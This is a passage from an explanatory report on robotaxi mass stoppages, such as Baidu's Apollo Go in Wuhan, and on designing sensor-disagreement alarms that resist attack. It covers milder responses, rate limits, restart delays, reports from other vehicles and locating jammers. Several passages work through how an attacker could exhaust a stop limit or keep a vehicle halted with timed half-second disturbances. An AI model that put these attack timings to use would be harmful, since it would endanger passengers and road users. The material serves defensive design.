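Reuters (2026) reported that at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police blamed a "system failure". Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis suffer mass malfunction on Wuhan roads* (2026) describes minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud service and carried out a minimal risk maneuver, stopping where they were. A lost connection would explain why so many stopped together.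 However, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had not published the exact cause by September.

Mass stoppages can also have causes other than a cautious rule. ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after San Francisco's July 2026 fireworks, and some ran out of power.

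A cone stops one car, but the power cut affected many that ran the same software and relied on the same staff. An attacker with a laser on one street can't directly reach a whole fleet. But a stopped car can hold up the cars behind it, and Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis blocked others during the power cut. A faulty update that made the alarm too sensitive could also stop every car that received it.

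### Milder responses and limits on stops

The most direct countermeasure is for the vehicle to slow down when its sensors disagree and stop only on stronger evidence, using the range of responses described in the previous section. Halving the speed from 50 to 25 km/h over 2 km adds 2.4 minutes to the trip. The vehicle keeps moving, but slowing down may not be enough if an attack has hidden a nearby pedestrian.

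A response milder than stopping can still deny service. In Steinberg and Gal's tests, instructions that kept the robot from stopping often left it raising false alerts or repeatedly acknowledging the warning instead of working. A car that crawls through a city all evening is also of little use. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore evaluates a safety monitor by how often it intervenes unnecessarily as well as by the errors it catches.

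A rate limit caps how often the alarm can stop the vehicle. If the limit is three stops an hour and each lasts 20 seconds, an attacker can keep the vehicle stopped for about a minute an hour. But the attacker could use up the three stops with crude disturbances and then launch a more dangerous attack while the vehicle ignores the alarm. It would be safer to limit only stops triggered solely by sensor disagreement, and to keep braking for any obstacle the vehicle detects in its path. Once the limit is reached, the vehicle could still slow down in response to further alarms.

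### Starting again

How long the vehicle stays stopped matters at least as much as how easily it stops. If a disturbance lasts $d$ seconds and the vehicle waits another $h$ seconds after it ends, the time lost per second of disturbance is

$$L = \frac{d+h}{d}$$

The table applies this to a disturbance of half a second, ignoring the time the vehicle needs to brake and speed up:

| When the vehicle drives on | Extra wait | Time lost per second of disturbance |
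|---|---|---|
| As soon as the sensors agree | 0 s | 1 s |
| After they have agreed for 2 s | 2 s | 5 s |
| After they have agreed for 10 s | 10 s | 21 s |
| After a technician arrives | 10 min | 20 min |

If the vehicle waits ten seconds after an alarm, an attacker can keep it stopped indefinitely by disturbing its sensors for half a second every ten seconds. Shortening the wait to two seconds means the attacker has to do this five times as often, which increases the chance of a failed attempt or of being caught.

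Automatic recovery is also risky because agreement between the sensors doesn't prove that the attack is over. The attacker may have paused, or may now be hiding a real obstacle from every sensor. The vehicle can reduce this risk by starting slowly. At 10 km/h, with half a second to react and braking at 7 m/s², it can stop within 2 m.

Some designs keep a person involved. The monitoring system in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) returns control to an automated vehicle only after a safety operator confirms that the problem is resolved. This is safer for a single car, but if a hundred cars stopped together, it would create another queue for operators. According to the same Chinese article on the Wuhan stoppage, a draft Chinese standard completed in June 2026 addresses that case by requiring an automated vehicle to respond sensibly using its own systems when communication is unstable or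 remote assistance fails.

### Asking other vehicles and finding the source

Reports from nearby vehicles can help expose a frustum attack, and they can also help a stopped vehicle drive on. If three cars have just driven through the spot where one vehicle's lidar shows an obstacle, that vehicle has good reason to continue carefully. However, the vehicle loses time waiting for the reports.

False reports from other vehicles are also a risk. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes checking these reports against the vehicle's own sensors, but warns that this fails if an attacker falsifies both. A vehicle whose alarm has just gone off is less able to make that check, because its own sensors may be under attack. Trusting reports too readily would be worse, since one false message could stop many vehicles. Requiring several independent reports makes such an attack harder,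 but leaves a vehicle on a quiet road without help.

Finding the source of a disturbance can mean identifying the affected sensor or locating where the disturbance comes from. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* suggests identifying the sensor by checking consistency over time as well as at single instants. The paper proposes switching to the more reliable sensor but does not test the design. A wrong choice would leave the vehicle relying only on the attacked sensor.

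A moving vehicle can sometimes locate a jammer by measuring its direction twice. If the directions are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ from the line of travel and the vehicle drives a distance $b$ between them, the jammer's distance from the second position is

$$r = \frac{b\,\sin\theta_1}{\sin(\theta_2-\theta_1)}$$

If a vehicle measures the jammer's direction as 20 degrees at one point and 30 degrees at another 10 m further on, the jammer is about 20 m from the second point. An error of one degree in each measurement could put the estimate anywhere from 16 to 26 m. A vehicle that stops after the first measurement can't take the second, so it would have to keep moving slowly or use another vehicle's measurement.

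The location could help police find a laser, but it doesn't get the vehicle moving again straight away. It's also little help in judging intent when the cause is an ordinary object. As PlanFuzz co-author Qi Alfred Chen says in an article by Bell for the University of California, Irvine, a vehicle can't determine whether someone left an object by the road on purpose.
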